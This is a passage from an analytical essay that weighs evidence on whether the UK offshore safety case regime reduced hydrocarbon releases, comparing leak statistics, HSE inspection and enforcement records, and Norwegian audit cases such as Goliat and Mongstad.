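A hydrocarbon release is an unintended escape of oil or gas. The Piper Alpha disaster began with one, when workers restarted a pump that had been out of service for maintenance and it leaked. Most releases never ignite, but each one could cause a fire or explosion, and they are common enough for statistical analysis.

*What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by the University of Aberdeen economists Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, is the most detailed analysis. It counts 4,294 releases in British waters from 1992 to 2012, an average of 215 a year. The authorities had classed 192 as major, 2,003 as significant and 2,099 as minor. The average number of major releases fell from 19 a year in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12.

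Raw counts can fall because there are fewer platforms, or because the remaining ones are of a kind that leaks less. To allow for this, the economists sorted installations into 60 groups by type (fixed or mobile), area of the North Sea, water depth and age. They then tracked each group through the 17 years from 1995 to 2011, using only releases from the oil and gas process itself and leaving out spills of diesel or lubricants. Their basic equation was:

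ln(expected releases) = a + b × year + (terms for type, area, depth and age) + ln(number of installations)

The last term turns the count into a rate per installation. The quantity of interest is e^b, the yearly rate ratio. A ratio of 0.97 means the release rate for installations of the same kind falls by 3% each year.

They estimated the equation with a Poisson model, which assumes that the counts vary about their average only as much as independent random events would. The actual counts varied nearly four times as much, so they also used a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation. In the table of results, "significant" means that a trend this strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if the true rate were constant.

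| Model | Yearly rate ratio | Change per year | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.968 | −3.2% | Yes |
| Negative binomial | 0.964 | −3.6% | Yes |
| Poisson, with oil price added | 0.992 | −0.8% | No |
| Negative binomial, with oil price added | 0.949 | −5.1% | No |
| Poisson, with oil price and production added | 1.021 | +2.1% | No |
| Negative binomial, with oil price and production added | 0.971 | −2.9% | No |

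The first two ratios, compounded over the 16 years from 1995 to 2011, give falls of 41% and 44%. The paper also gives a figure of 21% for the whole period, but this appears to be a misreading of a result of about 0.21 fewer releases a year in an average group. A reduction of two-fifths would be a real improvement in an ageing industry. Acheampong and colleagues attribute the reduction to the companies' and the regulator's commitment to reducing major hazards, in line with the principles of the safety case regime.

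I don't think their results support a conclusion that strong. The trend stops being significant once they add the price of oil, which they included because companies may cut safety spending when oil is cheap or push their equipment harder when it is expensive. This doesn't show that releases stayed level. In the negative binomial model, the estimated fall gets steeper, but the margin of error nearly doubles. Oil prices rose for much of the period, so the effect of higher prices is hard to separate from the effect of time in a model that includes both. Production poses a similar problem because British output peaked in 1999 and then declined, and a platform that handles less oil and gas may leak less even if it is managed no better.

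The timing is a bigger problem for the authors' explanation. In another version of the Poisson model, they estimated a separate rate for each year instead of fitting a steady trend. From 1996 to 2004, the release rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level. It then fell to 0.90 of that level in 2005, 0.74 in 2006 and 0.58 in 2008, and stayed near 0.6 until 2010. (The estimate for 2011 jumps to 4.7, which the paper doesn't explain and which probably reflects a fault in that year's data.)

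The improvement seems to have come about a decade after HSE accepted the first safety cases. The effect could have been slow, since companies take years to replace equipment and change habits. But if safety cases had been the main cause, we would expect at least some improvement in the first nine years, when operators were doing the work they had promised. A change in the mid-2000s is a more likely main cause. The revised safety case regulations took effect in 2006, after the decline had begun, and higher oil prices gave companies more money for maintenance.

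The economists could not test that last idea because companies keep their maintenance spending confidential. They also did not know how HSE chose which installations to inspect. If HSE inspected the leakiest installations more often after 2005, for example, the improvement would appear in the model as an effect of the passage of time.

The model may also have left out relevant data. It used only 534 of the 1,020 observations from 60 groups over 17 years, and the paper describes the other 486 as "zero-observations". Leaving these out does no harm if the groups contained no installations. But if they had installations and no releases, the model omits the safest part of the industry, and would understate the improvement if years without releases became more common.

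### Where the leaks were

The model is more useful for identifying which installations leaked most. In the negative binomial version, installations in more than 100 metres of water had about twice as many releases as similar ones in shallower water. Installations in the central North Sea had two and a half times as many as those further north. Differences this large between types of platform make it risky to compare operators or countries by their raw release totals.

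Installations between 10 and 20 years old had roughly 64–77% more releases than those under five, but those over 20 did not clearly have more than new ones. Acheampong and colleagues recommend that HSE concentrate on the middle group, which they associate with the cost-cutting CRINE years. Another possible explanation is that operators had rebuilt much of the oldest equipment. In the 1995 evaluation, operators planned by far the largest risk reductions for three of the oldest platforms.

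### What the leak counts can't compare

The regression starts in 1995, when the regulations had been in force for two years and most operators had already spent heavily. It therefore can't show how often platforms leaked before Piper Alpha. Leaks could have fallen sharply between the disaster in 1988 and 1994, so the flat leak rate over the following decade doesn't show that the reforms failed.

The economists also did not compare Britain with a country that had no safety case regime, even though safety equipment improved everywhere during these years. Such a comparison would have had its own problem, because the large oil companies worked in many countries. In the 1995 survey, 15 of 16 oil companies said the British regulations had benefited their operations abroad. If that is true, even a good comparison country would have benefited somewhat from the British regime, and the difference between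 the two countries would understate its effect.

Norway would be a natural comparison because it has no formal safety case, but the Norwegian studies that Acheampong and colleagues review look at why some installations leak more than others. One found that leaks between 2008 and 2014 happened most often during preventive maintenance, which crews typically carry out on night shifts. Another found that installations with worse scores on surveys of workplace attitudes to safety had more leaks. These findings help an operator decide what to fix, but they don't isolate the effect of a law.

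Onshore regimes have the same difficulty. The European Union's Seveso directives, which require large chemical sites to submit safety reports, bind every member state, so the Union has no unregulated group for comparison. The Australian state of Victoria introduced safety cases for major hazard plants after an explosion at the Longford gas plant killed two workers in 1998. Comparing Victoria with other Australian states could be more informative, but it would require consistent records of leaks at similar plants from before and after the rules changed.

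Even perfect leak counts would measure only part of a safety case's effect, because a safety case is supposed to reduce the damage a leak does as well as the number of leaks. HSE's early assessments led to heat shields on the way to the lifeboats and fireproofing on a platform's legs, which could save a crew without preventing any leaks. Leak counts could also fall while the danger grew, for instance if an operator repaired its pipework but let its fire pumps decay.

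### Releases since 2024

Recent counts of offshore hydrocarbon releases are far below the old average of 215 a year. The table combines figures from HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 92 | 67 | 19 | 17 |
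| Excluding those reportable only under rules from the EU directive | 62 | 56 | 15 | 11 |
| Classed as significant | 27 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Classed as major | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total fell by 27% between 2024 and 2025, but most of the drop was in releases that companies had to report only because of the EU directive. Without those, the count fell by 10%, from 62 to 56. Random variation would typically move a count of about 60 by about eight from one year to the next, so a fall of six is not evidence that safety changed.

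The long decline in dangerous events since the 1990s is probably real, but smaller than in the raw numbers. Britain changed its reporting rules in 2014 and 2015, and output had been falling since 1999. The recent figures are also unvalidated. According to its published minutes (HSE, 2025), HSE reviews every incident report and deletes those it judges to be below the reporting threshold, so the total depends partly on its decisions.

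The severity classes need similar care, because they don't depend only on how much escaped. They follow definitions that the authorities agreed with the industry. In 2025, a release recorded as 6,890 kg of gas on the Golden Eagle platform counted as minor, while one recorded as 0.05 kg on Magnus counted as significant. Some of these entries may be mistakes.

By the end of 2025, Britain had gone six years without a major offshore release. *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), had already highlighted the first five of those years. The run ended on 22 February 2026, when 500 kg of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Major releases happened more than once a month in the 1990s, so one in six years is a large improvement, even if the classification has shifted somewhat.

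HSE has been less satisfied than these numbers might suggest. It warned the industry about stagnating safety performance in 2018, according to its *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025). It issued another warning in *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025). Isolation means sealing off a section of pipe or equipment from the oil and gas around it so that people can work on it. HSE names isolation failures as one of the main causes of releases, many of which could kill people if they ignited, and its inspectors still find serious failings. Piper Alpha's leaking pump had just come out of maintenance, so operators have known about this kind of danger for nearly four decades.

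Injury statistics are a poor substitute for leak counts. In Britain in 2024, injury rates rose while major releases stayed at zero and the maintenance backlog shrank. Slips, trips and falls remained the most common cause of injury. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA (2026), reported no deaths in 2025 and injury rates close to a five-year low. But a platform with few injuries can still have a badly corroded gas pipe, so these injury figures are weak evidence about the major accidents that safety cases exist to prevent.

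### Asking the people involved

In 2020, HSE had to review *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. It recommended keeping them and described the safety case system as the most effective way to control major hazards offshore.

The evidence for this verdict comes from *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019). Burger planned to assess whether the risk of major accidents had fallen, which was the right question, but he answered it by asking people whether they agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to manage those risks. Of those who replied, 20 of 21 in the duty holders' survey agreed, as did 12 of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors.

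These people know the industry well, and the agreement between companies and workers deserves some weight, especially since companies might have been expected to complain about a costly rule. But most of the respondents had built their working practices around safety cases, and the inspectors were judging a system they ran themselves. Nobody asked them to compare it with a specific alternative. Even near-unanimous approval doesn't show whether platforms became less likely to explode.

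One respondent in the duty holders' survey strongly disagreed, arguing that a company's whole management system controls major hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". Burger gave this little weight because nobody else had written anything similar. Yet others in the review complained that safety cases were growing so long and complex that they were becoming less effective and no use for sharing with the workforce.

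The review was also early, since companies had until July 2018 to bring their safety cases into line with the 2015 rules and HSE collected its evidence in 2019. The regulator and the industry agreed this was too soon to judge the continuing effects, so the review concentrated on the transition. It found that 320 installations had made the change at a cost of about £43 million, about £23 million less than expected. Respondents didn't think the new rules had necessarily made workers safer than the 2005 rules had, although many welcomed the closer attention to the environment.

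The review did record one concrete effect on an operator. Under the 2015 rules, if the safety regulator decides that an operator can no longer meet its duties, it must notify the licensing authority, which must then end that operator's appointment. By 2020, the authorities had used this power once.

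## What do inspectors find, and how often do they act on it?

Inspections are more direct evidence of how operators behave than leak counts or opinion surveys, because an inspector can compare what happens on a platform with what the law and the safety case require. HSE publishes its offshore inspection results every year. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025) summarises the figures for 2024, when HSE carried out 125 planned inspections on 102 installations. Inspectors pick a few topics for each visit, such as maintenance or evacuation, and score the operator on each one. Of the 477 scores they gave, 30% were poor, very poor or unacceptable. HSE also recorded 616 non-compliances that year, issued 21 improvement notices and 2 prohibition notices, and brought no prosecutions.

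That is one notice for every 27 non-compliances. In other recent years the ratio was about the same or lower.

| | Non-compliances | Improvement notices | Prohibition notices | Non-compliances per notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,152 | 37 | 6 | 27 |
| 2018 | 1,254 | 30 | 2 | 39 |
| 2019 | 1,062 | 20 | 6 | 41 |
| 2020 | 899 | 24 | 2 | 35 |
| 2021 | 757 | 28 | 0 | 27 |
| 2022 | 1,083 | 30 | 0 | 36 |
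| 2024 | 616 | 21 | 2 | 27 |

HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) gives the figures for 2017 to 2021, except the 757. That number is HSE's later revision of a provisional 752 and appears in Pinsent Masons' *Reports shine light on offshore oil and gas health and safety*. Energy Voice reported the non-compliances for 2022. The notices for that year come from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary records. The minister's counts differ a little from HSE's. For 2021, the answer lists 24 notices, compared with 28 in HSE's report.

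A low ratio of notices to breaches could mean that inspectors are lenient or that they record many minor faults. One notice can also cover several related breaches. Many breaches are too minor to need a notice, and HSE deals with most breaches by letter.

### What happens after a poor score

Poor scores are a better basis for comparison because they leave out trivial faults. HSE scores each topic by the gap between the control it expects and the control it finds. *Summary Report Multinational Audit 2023* (Döerband, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scale for a joint audit by North Sea regulators and gives the response an inspector should start from at each score.

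| Score | Rating | Starting point for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exemplary | None |
| 20 | Fully compliant | None |
| 30 | Broadly compliant | Letter or verbal warning |
| 40 | Poor | Notice or letter |
| 50 | Very poor | Notice or letter |
| 60 | Unacceptable | Prosecution or notice |

About 143 of the 2024 scores were poor or worse, and there were 23 notices that year. If each notice dealt with a different one of these scores, about 120 of them, or five in six, led to nothing stronger than a letter. The same calculation for 2021 gives two in three. These shares would be lower if some notices covered several poor scores, and higher if some followed accidents instead of inspections.

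The scale allows this, since inspectors may respond with a letter to anything short of "unacceptable". But an operator whose inspector notices neglected maintenance should usually expect a letter with no legal force of its own. In the earlier example of a postponed repair, an operator that expected trivial sanctions did better by waiting.

The 30% figure is the share of inspection scores that were poor, not the share of British installations in poor condition. Inspectors gave each installation nearly five scores on average, so the 143 poor scores could have come from as few as about 30 installations or from all 102. HSE also inspects the more hazardous installations and the poorer performers more often and in greater depth, so the results probably look worse than the industry as a whole.

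Operators outside Britain don't seem to have been doing much better, however. Döerband and colleagues published 34 indicative scores from eight audits of drilling companies and their rigs in six countries, and 11 (32%) were poor or worse. Two of the audits were in Norway, which has no formal safety case. The sample is far too small to rank the countries.

It is also hard to tell whether compliance is improving. HSE made 126 inspections in 2018 and 125 in 2024, and over that time the number of non-compliances halved. But scores didn't improve to match: inspectors rated 34% of topics poor or worse in 2020, 26% in 2021 and 30% in 2024. If operators had really halved their breaches, the share of poor scores would probably have fallen too, unless HSE had become better at choosing weak spots to inspect. Inspectors may also have changed how they count non-compliances, for instance by recording several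 related faults as one.

The jump in 2022 is just as ambiguous. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons linked that year's maintenance breaches to work that piled up during Covid lockdowns. HSE also made only 114 inspections in 2021, the fewest in five years, so it may have found more in 2022 because it inspected more.

One year without prosecutions is weak evidence of how often HSE acts on breaches, because cases can take years to reach court. In Scotland, HSE can't prosecute and must report cases to the public prosecutor. Still, Moore counts only three prosecutions in 2023, and HSE secured one conviction in 2021, when it recorded more than 750 breaches.

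### What goes wrong

Maintenance was the most common type of breach in 2021, 2022 and 2024. In 2021 it accounted for 141 non-compliances, followed by the physical condition of the plant with 83. HSE classed another 72, nearly one in ten, as failures of leadership and management. Between 2021 and 2022, breaches in emergency arrangements doubled from 65 to 131. Breaches in control of work, the permits and checks that control who may do which job and when, rose from 63 to 120.

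HSE issued fewer notices for maintenance over the same years. According to the ministerial answer, 24 of the 47 notices in 2017 concerned maintenance, compared with 6 of the 30 in 2022. The counts alone don't show whether HSE judged the later breaches to be less serious or became more reluctant to issue notices for them.

In many breaches, the operator has failed to do what its own written arrangements require. For example, when inspectors visited Shell's Shearwater platform in April 2023, they found that the company was not following its 2021 arrangements for safety-critical equipment, according to Energy Voice. HSE issued an improvement notice the next month.

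The clearest account of the gap between written procedures and practice comes from HSE's inspections of isolation, the sealing-off of equipment before maintenance. In December 2025 HSE published the failings it kept finding in this work. Scott Templeton, one of its principal specialist inspectors, said most operators have procedures that broadly match HSE's guidance. The problem, he said, was that people weren't following them.

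But most of the failings on HSE's list are in documents. Risk assessments miss trapped fluids and sources of pressure, and electronic systems encourage staff to copy and paste from one job to another. Drawings don't match the actual pipework. Step-by-step instructions for applying and removing an isolation are missing or vague. Some companies' tools for choosing an isolation method specify a lower standard than the guidance does.

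Both accounts can be true if a company has a sound general procedure but poor paperwork for particular jobs. An assessor who reads a safety case onshore mostly sees the general procedure. To find the faulty drawing or the copied risk assessment, someone has to go to the platform and check a job.

One failing on the list was that some operators went ahead with complicated isolations that relied on several leaking valves, when they could have waited until the plant was shut down. HSE concluded that the risks were not as low as reasonably practicable. The decision not to wait suggests a commercial motive, because working while the rest of the plant runs avoids lost production. HSE didn't say how often it had found this failing or any of the others.

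### The same faults in 2007

HSE had found similar problems two decades earlier. Between 2004 and 2007 its Key Programme 3 (KP3) examined how well operators maintained their safety-critical elements, the equipment that prevents a major accident or limits the damage. Inspectors visited nearly 100 installations run by 33 duty holders. HSE started the programme because of growing concern about the state of the platforms and because two people had died in 2002 when equipment failed, according to Powell (2008), in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. (Powell was then head of HSE's offshore division.)

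According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three inspectors, two of them technical specialists, marked each topic green, amber or red. Amber meant HSE thought a letter was appropriate, and red meant it was considering enforcement.

More than half of the sites had plant in poor physical condition, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). Energy Voice reported that only half of the deluge equipment, which sprays water on fires, passed a test. Backlogs of non-routine maintenance reached 26,000 hours, which is 13 years of work for one person at the 2,000 hours a year that HSE counts as full-time offshore.

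The law required every one of these installations to have an accepted safety case. Powell's findings help explain why that hadn't kept the equipment in order. Many companies claimed in their safety cases that continuous improvement made their safety management better than average, but few had a formal structure for continuous improvement. Their performance standards were often too general to measure equipment against. A useful standard might set the longest time a shutdown valve may take to close. Without standards like that, managers onshore couldn't tell whether their equipment was good enough, and an inspector would have had trouble showing that it wasn't. The workforce often didn't understand how the safety case related to the equipment they looked after.

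This weakens one of the main arguments for safety cases, that they give inspectors commitments to hold the operator to. The argument works only if those commitments are specific enough for an inspector to tell when the operator has broken them.

Powell also criticised senior managers for giving maintenance too little priority and for often monitoring figures on everyday injuries rather than warning signs of a major accident. Financial analysts regularly compared companies' costs, which created constant pressure to cut them, and nothing similar pushed companies to reduce risk. HSE wanted engineers to have a strong reporting line to the board.

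Drilling rigs did better than production platforms on most topics, even though both worked under the same safety case rules. Powell suggests several commercial reasons. Owners can sell their rigs, so they have a reason to look after them. Clients audit rigs before and during a hire, and a rig that breaks down stops earning. Management teams were also smaller and closer to the work. This fits the idea that incentives matter more than the safety case itself, but the evidence is weak. KP3 covered only 10 rigs, and rigs are simpler than platforms and have more idle time for repairs.

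Even the rigs maintained safety-critical equipment no better than the platforms did. HSE was particularly worried about the deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of the temporary refuge, where the crew shelters in an emergency. Powell notes that all of these had been recognised as key issues at the time of Piper Alpha.

HSE reported good progress in 2009, but the backlog of safety-critical maintenance then grew again. Industry figures in OE Digital's *Tackling the backlog* put the average at about 1,950 hours per installation in 2009 and 8,900 in 2014. The averages depend on which companies reported, but a rise of more than fourfold is hard to dismiss. Oil sold for around $100 a barrel for much of this period, so a shortage of money doesn't convincingly explain the rise. The growing backlog also counts against the suggestion that high oil prices in the mid-2000s reduced leaks by paying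 for more maintenance, since even higher prices later didn't keep the backlog down.

The 2023 joint audit of drilling companies found obvious equipment defects that the owners had either missed in their own audits or left unrepaired. Some companies' risk assessments were too optimistic about the consequences of an accident, as critics of safety cases would predict. These types of fault have clearly persisted since 2007, but the records don't show whether they are as serious as they were then, because KP3's traffic-light ratings and today's scores measure different things.

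### What the people in charge knew

Between January 2022 and May 2024, HSE inspected leadership at 13 production operators to see how they had responded to its 2018 warning about stagnating safety performance. It carried out one more inspection in October 2024. SAFTENG's *Process Safety Leadership Assessment (UK’s HSE Energy Division)* reproduces HSE's description of the method. A dedicated core team did the inspections to keep them consistent, using HSE's existing guidance on leadership in major hazard industries. The team didn't score or rank the operators.

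HSE found that the industry as a whole understood well why leadership matters for preventing major accidents. In a press release, HSE (2025) also praised operators for examining their own weaknesses and working with other companies to a degree it had not seen before. It reported better involvement of the workforce and its elected safety representatives.

HSE found that the industry was willing to accept more degradation of its barriers against major accidents rather than fix them. The industry had lost skills and knowledge through job cuts. It also struggled with cumulative risk, the combined effect of several faults that may each look tolerable.

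Assessing faults one at a time can hide their cumulative risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that a gas leak becomes a disaster only if the gas detector, the shutdown valve and the deluge system all fail, and each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. If poor maintenance doubles each chance to 2 in 10, the chance that all three fail rises eightfold, to 8 in 1,000. A manager who assesses the three faults separately will see only that each risk has doubled, and may accept all of them.

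HSE said the programme had led to "major safety improvements". Most of what it described was better cooperation and understanding, which may lead to safer platforms but doesn't show that they are safer. Without scores, outsiders can't tell how much any operator changed, and directors can't tell from the findings how their own company compares with its rivals.

In its 2007 KP3 report, HSE thought that companies didn't understand the role of barriers well. By 2024 it praised their understanding but criticised their willingness to leave barriers degraded. If both judgements are right, ignorance is no longer the main obstacle, and better training or a clearer safety case won't achieve much unless boards also change what they are prepared to pay for.

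That reading depends on how far inspectors can trust what leaders tell them. Döerband and colleagues expected company leaders to be good at giving suitable answers, so they checked those answers against conditions on a rig. The leaders could explain what worried them most and said they wanted a clear view from the boardroom to the drill floor. Offshore, inspectors found basic failures that should have been visible from both the boardroom and the drill floor. When an audit finds serious faults, the report suggests asking the leaders "why did it take the regulator to identify the deficiency?"

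### Shell Penguins

Shell itself reportedly identified a fault in its Penguins platform but built the platform with it anyway. Penguins, a floating vessel that produces and stores oil about 150 km north of Shetland, was Shell's first new installation in the British North Sea for more than 20 years. Production began in February 2025. On 21 April, 95.3 kg of gas escaped. Gas detectors picked it up, production stopped immediately and nobody was hurt.

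HSE blamed "unsuitable plant design", Baker reports in *‘Unsuitable design’ blamed for gas release at Shell’s new North Sea facility*. The fault was in the system that vents unwanted gas. A vessel called a knockout drum separates liquid from the gas, and on Penguins the liquid then ran into an open drain, from which any gas that got in could escape into the air. Experts told Baker that the design was outdated and suitable, if at all, only for sites on land far from anything that could ignite the gas. They were surprised that Shell's hazard and operability study hadn't caught it. In such a study, a team checks each section of a design for what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature went wrong.

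The 2018 study seems to have identified the problem. *Shell advised to change 'unsuitable' North Sea platform design* (The Chemical Engineer, 2026) quotes a source involved with the design team as saying that the study found the open drains could increase the risk of a release and explicitly recommended changing them. That was more than six years before the leak, while the vessel was still being designed. The claim rests on one anonymous source, but Shell did not deny it when the magazine asked. Shell said it had carried out a thorough review and learned lessons, but it has not explained publicly why it kept the drains.

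None of the outside checks caught the problem before the gas escaped. An operator's safety case doesn't include a risk assessment for each component, so HSE could accept the Penguins safety case without considering the drum. Its inspectors visited in July 2024 but looked at other topics. Baker says inspectors don't necessarily question a design choice if the company appears to have done the right studies. That is a reasonable way to use scarce inspectors, but at Penguins it meant they relied on a study whose advice the company had apparently not followed.

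After the leak, HSE served an improvement notice in May 2025 that required Shell to correct a design it could have changed on paper in 2018. Shell had until 30 November to comply. In December, responsibility for the remaining work passed to Adura, a new company that combines Shell's and Equinor's British offshore assets. Adura says it has since finished the work.

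## Do operators put faults right once they are told to?

Counts of British notices show how often HSE orders a repair, but not whether the operator makes it by the deadline. The most detailed evidence on that comes from Norway. In January 2019 its Office of the Auditor General, which audits the government for parliament, published *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up*. The PSA is the Petroleum Safety Authority, the regulator now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority.

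The auditors concluded that, in the cases they examined, the regulator's supervision had a limited effect on how companies dealt with safety problems. They called this "serious", the second most severe of their four grades of criticism. Dag Terje Andersen, who chaired the parliamentary committee that took up the report, said the audit office very rarely uses that word, according to Petro.no's *Vi har hatt for stor tillit til oljeselskapene*.

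### How the auditors chose their cases

The auditors interviewed the regulator, its ministry, companies, employers' associations and trade unions. They searched the regulator's archive and compiled a database of 582 audit reports from 2013 to 2017. They also studied the regulator's work in depth at four sites: Goliat, a new production platform in the Barents Sea; Songa Endurance, a drilling rig that lost control of a well; and two onshore plants, the Mongstad refinery and the Nyhamna gas plant.

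The auditors picked these four sites because each particularly needed supervision. Anniken Hauglie, the minister responsible, objected that such demanding projects didn't represent the industry or the regulator's work as a whole. She was right that four troubled sites can't show how often Norwegian operators leave faults unrepaired. But the auditors replied that the regulator had followed these sites more closely than usual. This is clearly true of Goliat and the two plants on land, so a lack of attention from the regulator can't explain the faults that persisted there. It is less clearly true of Songa Endurance, where the auditors counted only one audit in five years.

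Three of the four cases involve Equinor, the Norwegian state-controlled company called Statoil until 2018. It accounts for more than 70% of Norwegian petroleum activity, so its frequent appearance doesn't show that it is worse than other operators.

### How the regulator closes a finding

When inspectors find a breach, the company normally has to send the regulator a plan for correcting it. The regulator closes the matter once it trusts that the company has identified, planned or carried out sufficient measures. A written explanation is usually enough, so a company can get a finding closed by promising a repair. The regulator decides case by case whether to ask for documents or go back and check.

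The regulator can go further by issuing a legally binding order, and it can impose a coercive fine on a company that misses the order's deadline. It can also halt operations, penalise a company for breaking working environment law, or report the company to the police.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and site checks | 94 | 119 | 132 | 116 | 121 |
| Breaches found | 276 | 301 | 259 | 207 | 225 |
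| Orders | 9 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Coercive fines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halts of operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports to the police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

That is one order for every 51 breaches, somewhat fewer than Britain's one notice for every 27 to 41. The two countries record breaches differently, so the gap may mean little. The row of zeros for coercive fines is more informative, because the regulator had never imposed one before or during these years, and a company that ignored an order therefore had little reason to expect one.

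The regulator told the auditors that companies regard an order as a severe response, and that orders are often the most effective way to get improvements. It thought penalties for breaking working environment law had little effect because oil companies have large cash flows. That may be true of a capped, one-off penalty, but it is a weaker argument against coercive fines, which are meant to make further delay expensive.

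The public prosecutor's office in Rogaland counted about 60 fines for offshore offences since 1986, none of which came from a case the regulator had reported. According to the prosecutors, the regulator said at a meeting in 2014 that it would start reporting cases, but four years later it hadn't reported any. But it had helped the police with 28 investigations between 2013 and 2017, and it saw no need to report cases the police were already handling.

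### Goliat

The Italian company Eni ran Goliat and owned it jointly with Equinor, which held 35%. Hyundai built the platform in South Korea, and it reached Norway two years late and about 18 billion kroner over budget. Its designers enclosed the processing equipment to protect it from the Arctic cold. Leaking gas can therefore collect quickly, so it is vital to control anything that could ignite it, such as sparks from faulty electrical equipment.

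The regulator found deficiencies in this control in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2015. When Eni applied to start up the platform in February 2015, its safety representatives attached a warning that the company's records listed unfinished jobs as complete. That June, inspectors found that Eni had recorded breaches in crane work and materials handling as corrected when it had done nothing about them. In September, they found that Eni still didn't have all its ignition sources under control.

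In December 2015 the regulator asked Eni for documents showing that every safety system worked. It also took the unusual step of asking Equinor, as part-owner, to assess whether the platform was ready. Eni replied with a plan for the remaining work. On 19 January 2016 the regulator gave its consent, on condition that Eni carried out the plan and Equinor completed its review. Equinor's report, dated 12 February, found a lot of work outstanding and disagreement within Eni about its progress on the ignition sources. The regulator didn't ask for the report or check that Eni had met the conditions. On 11 March both companies wrote that the platform was ready, and production began the next day.

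Delay would have been expensive. The oil price had nearly halved in autumn 2014, and according to an official calculation in October 2015, the field would be only marginally profitable even if production started that November. Still, Eni, Equinor and the platform's safety representatives all told the auditors that the consent had been appropriate given what people knew at the time. The representatives had no obvious reason to protect the regulator, so their view deserves weight, though it is a better defence of giving conditional consent than of failing to check the conditions.

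Over the next 18 months, the regulator issued Eni several orders about crane work, emergency power, a serious injury and the general state of the platform. It returned to the electrical equipment in September 2017, partly because workers had reported concerns. Goliat was already shut down for maintenance. After another report that Eni meant to restart over the objections of its safety staff, the regulator forbade production until Eni had surveyed the platform's electric motors for ignition risks and reduced those risks. Inspectors went on board in November to check the work, and the regulator let production resume in December.

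This order got Eni to fix part of the problem in about two months, after repeated findings had failed to do so in five years. It differed from most of the earlier responses in that inspectors checked the result and Eni lost production until it complied. The regulator had followed up only one of its four earlier orders about Goliat with a supervisory visit or audit, and had accepted Eni's account for the others.

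Eni blamed the persistent faults partly on the size and complexity of the project and partly on frequent changes of directors and project managers. The turnover may have encouraged managers to leave old faults to their successors, or left nobody knowing what remained to be done. The auditors didn't show that Eni deliberately lied about its repairs. Its own records were so unreliable that they may have misled its managers.

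Goliat also provides a rough measure of what site checks add. The regulator carried out 17 audits between the start of construction and the start of production. It found an average of three breaches when inspectors looked at the platform or shipyard, and 0.5 when they relied on documents and interviews. Inspectors may have visited sites where they already expected trouble, so physical checks probably didn't cause the whole sixfold difference. But a regulator that relied on documents alone would probably have missed many breaches.

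### Mongstad

Pipes at Equinor's Mongstad refinery repeatedly corroded beneath their insulation. Finding this corrosion usually means stripping off the insulation, which is slow and expensive. In November 2012 a corroded pipe released steam that could have killed four people. The regulator found that Equinor's system for controlling such corrosion was inadequate. Equinor described its remedies in a letter in April 2013, and in September the regulator closed its investigation, noting that it could check the results later. Its inspectors did not physically check Equinor's repairs before the next serious leak, in October 2016.

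Equinor did not mention in its letter that it had cut the budget for this maintenance in 2010, 2011 and 2012 without analysing the risk. Under its own strategy, it should have inspected or maintained every pipe at risk by 2014. By the time of the 2016 leak, it had done so for 45% of them.

The regulator had another chance to notice in January 2016, when it audited this subject. It knew that leaks had increased sharply and that corrosion under insulation caused about half of them. But it audited Equinor's management systems and didn't inspect the pipes. It recorded no breaches, only two "improvement points", its term for weaknesses where it lacks the evidence to establish a breach.

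On 25 October a worker turned a valve on a pipe carrying hydrogen-rich gas, and the rusted metal broke. The gas didn't ignite. Nobody had maintained that end of the pipe since 1983. Equinor's own investigators found that the amount of maintenance at the refinery had depended on the available budget rather than the risk. According to one trade union, staff had warned about corrosion as early as 2001, and a 2013 internal report had named the unit that later leaked.

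The regulator admitted that it should have gone to Mongstad earlier and checked more of the plant, but said that finding breaches or issuing orders wouldn't necessarily have prevented the leak. That is fair, since inspectors could easily have examined the wrong pipes. Equinor was able to do much more maintenance once it chose to, and in 2017 and 2018 it carried out or planned three to four times as much surface maintenance as its previous average. The leak, a new order and closer supervision all came within a few months, so it is impossible to tell which of them led to the increase.

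Equinor's internal study of a smaller incident, at Mongstad in 2014, also found that staff had marked remedies for earlier unauthorised logins as complete when nobody had carried them out. An employee of an Indian contractor had restarted a server while a ship was loading petrol, which forced staff to mix the cargo by hand. The regulator learned of the incident two years later, when the media reported it. It read the internal study but recorded only one improvement point, because it considered the faults to be in office systems outside its remit. Two unions disagreed, because the contractor had in practice been able to reach the refinery's control systems.

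### Songa Endurance

On 15 October 2016 the crew of Songa Endurance was closing an old well for Equinor on the Troll field. Equinor's standard programme recommended setting a plug deep in the well before removing equipment from the top. To save 12 hours, its engineers decided to rely on valves in the well's tubing instead. They overlooked that a pressure test could open the valves. When the valves opened, gas and water shot about 50 metres up the derrick and threw equipment weighing two to three tonnes across the drill floor. The crew shut the well in about a minute and nobody was physically injured, but stabilising the well took well over a week.

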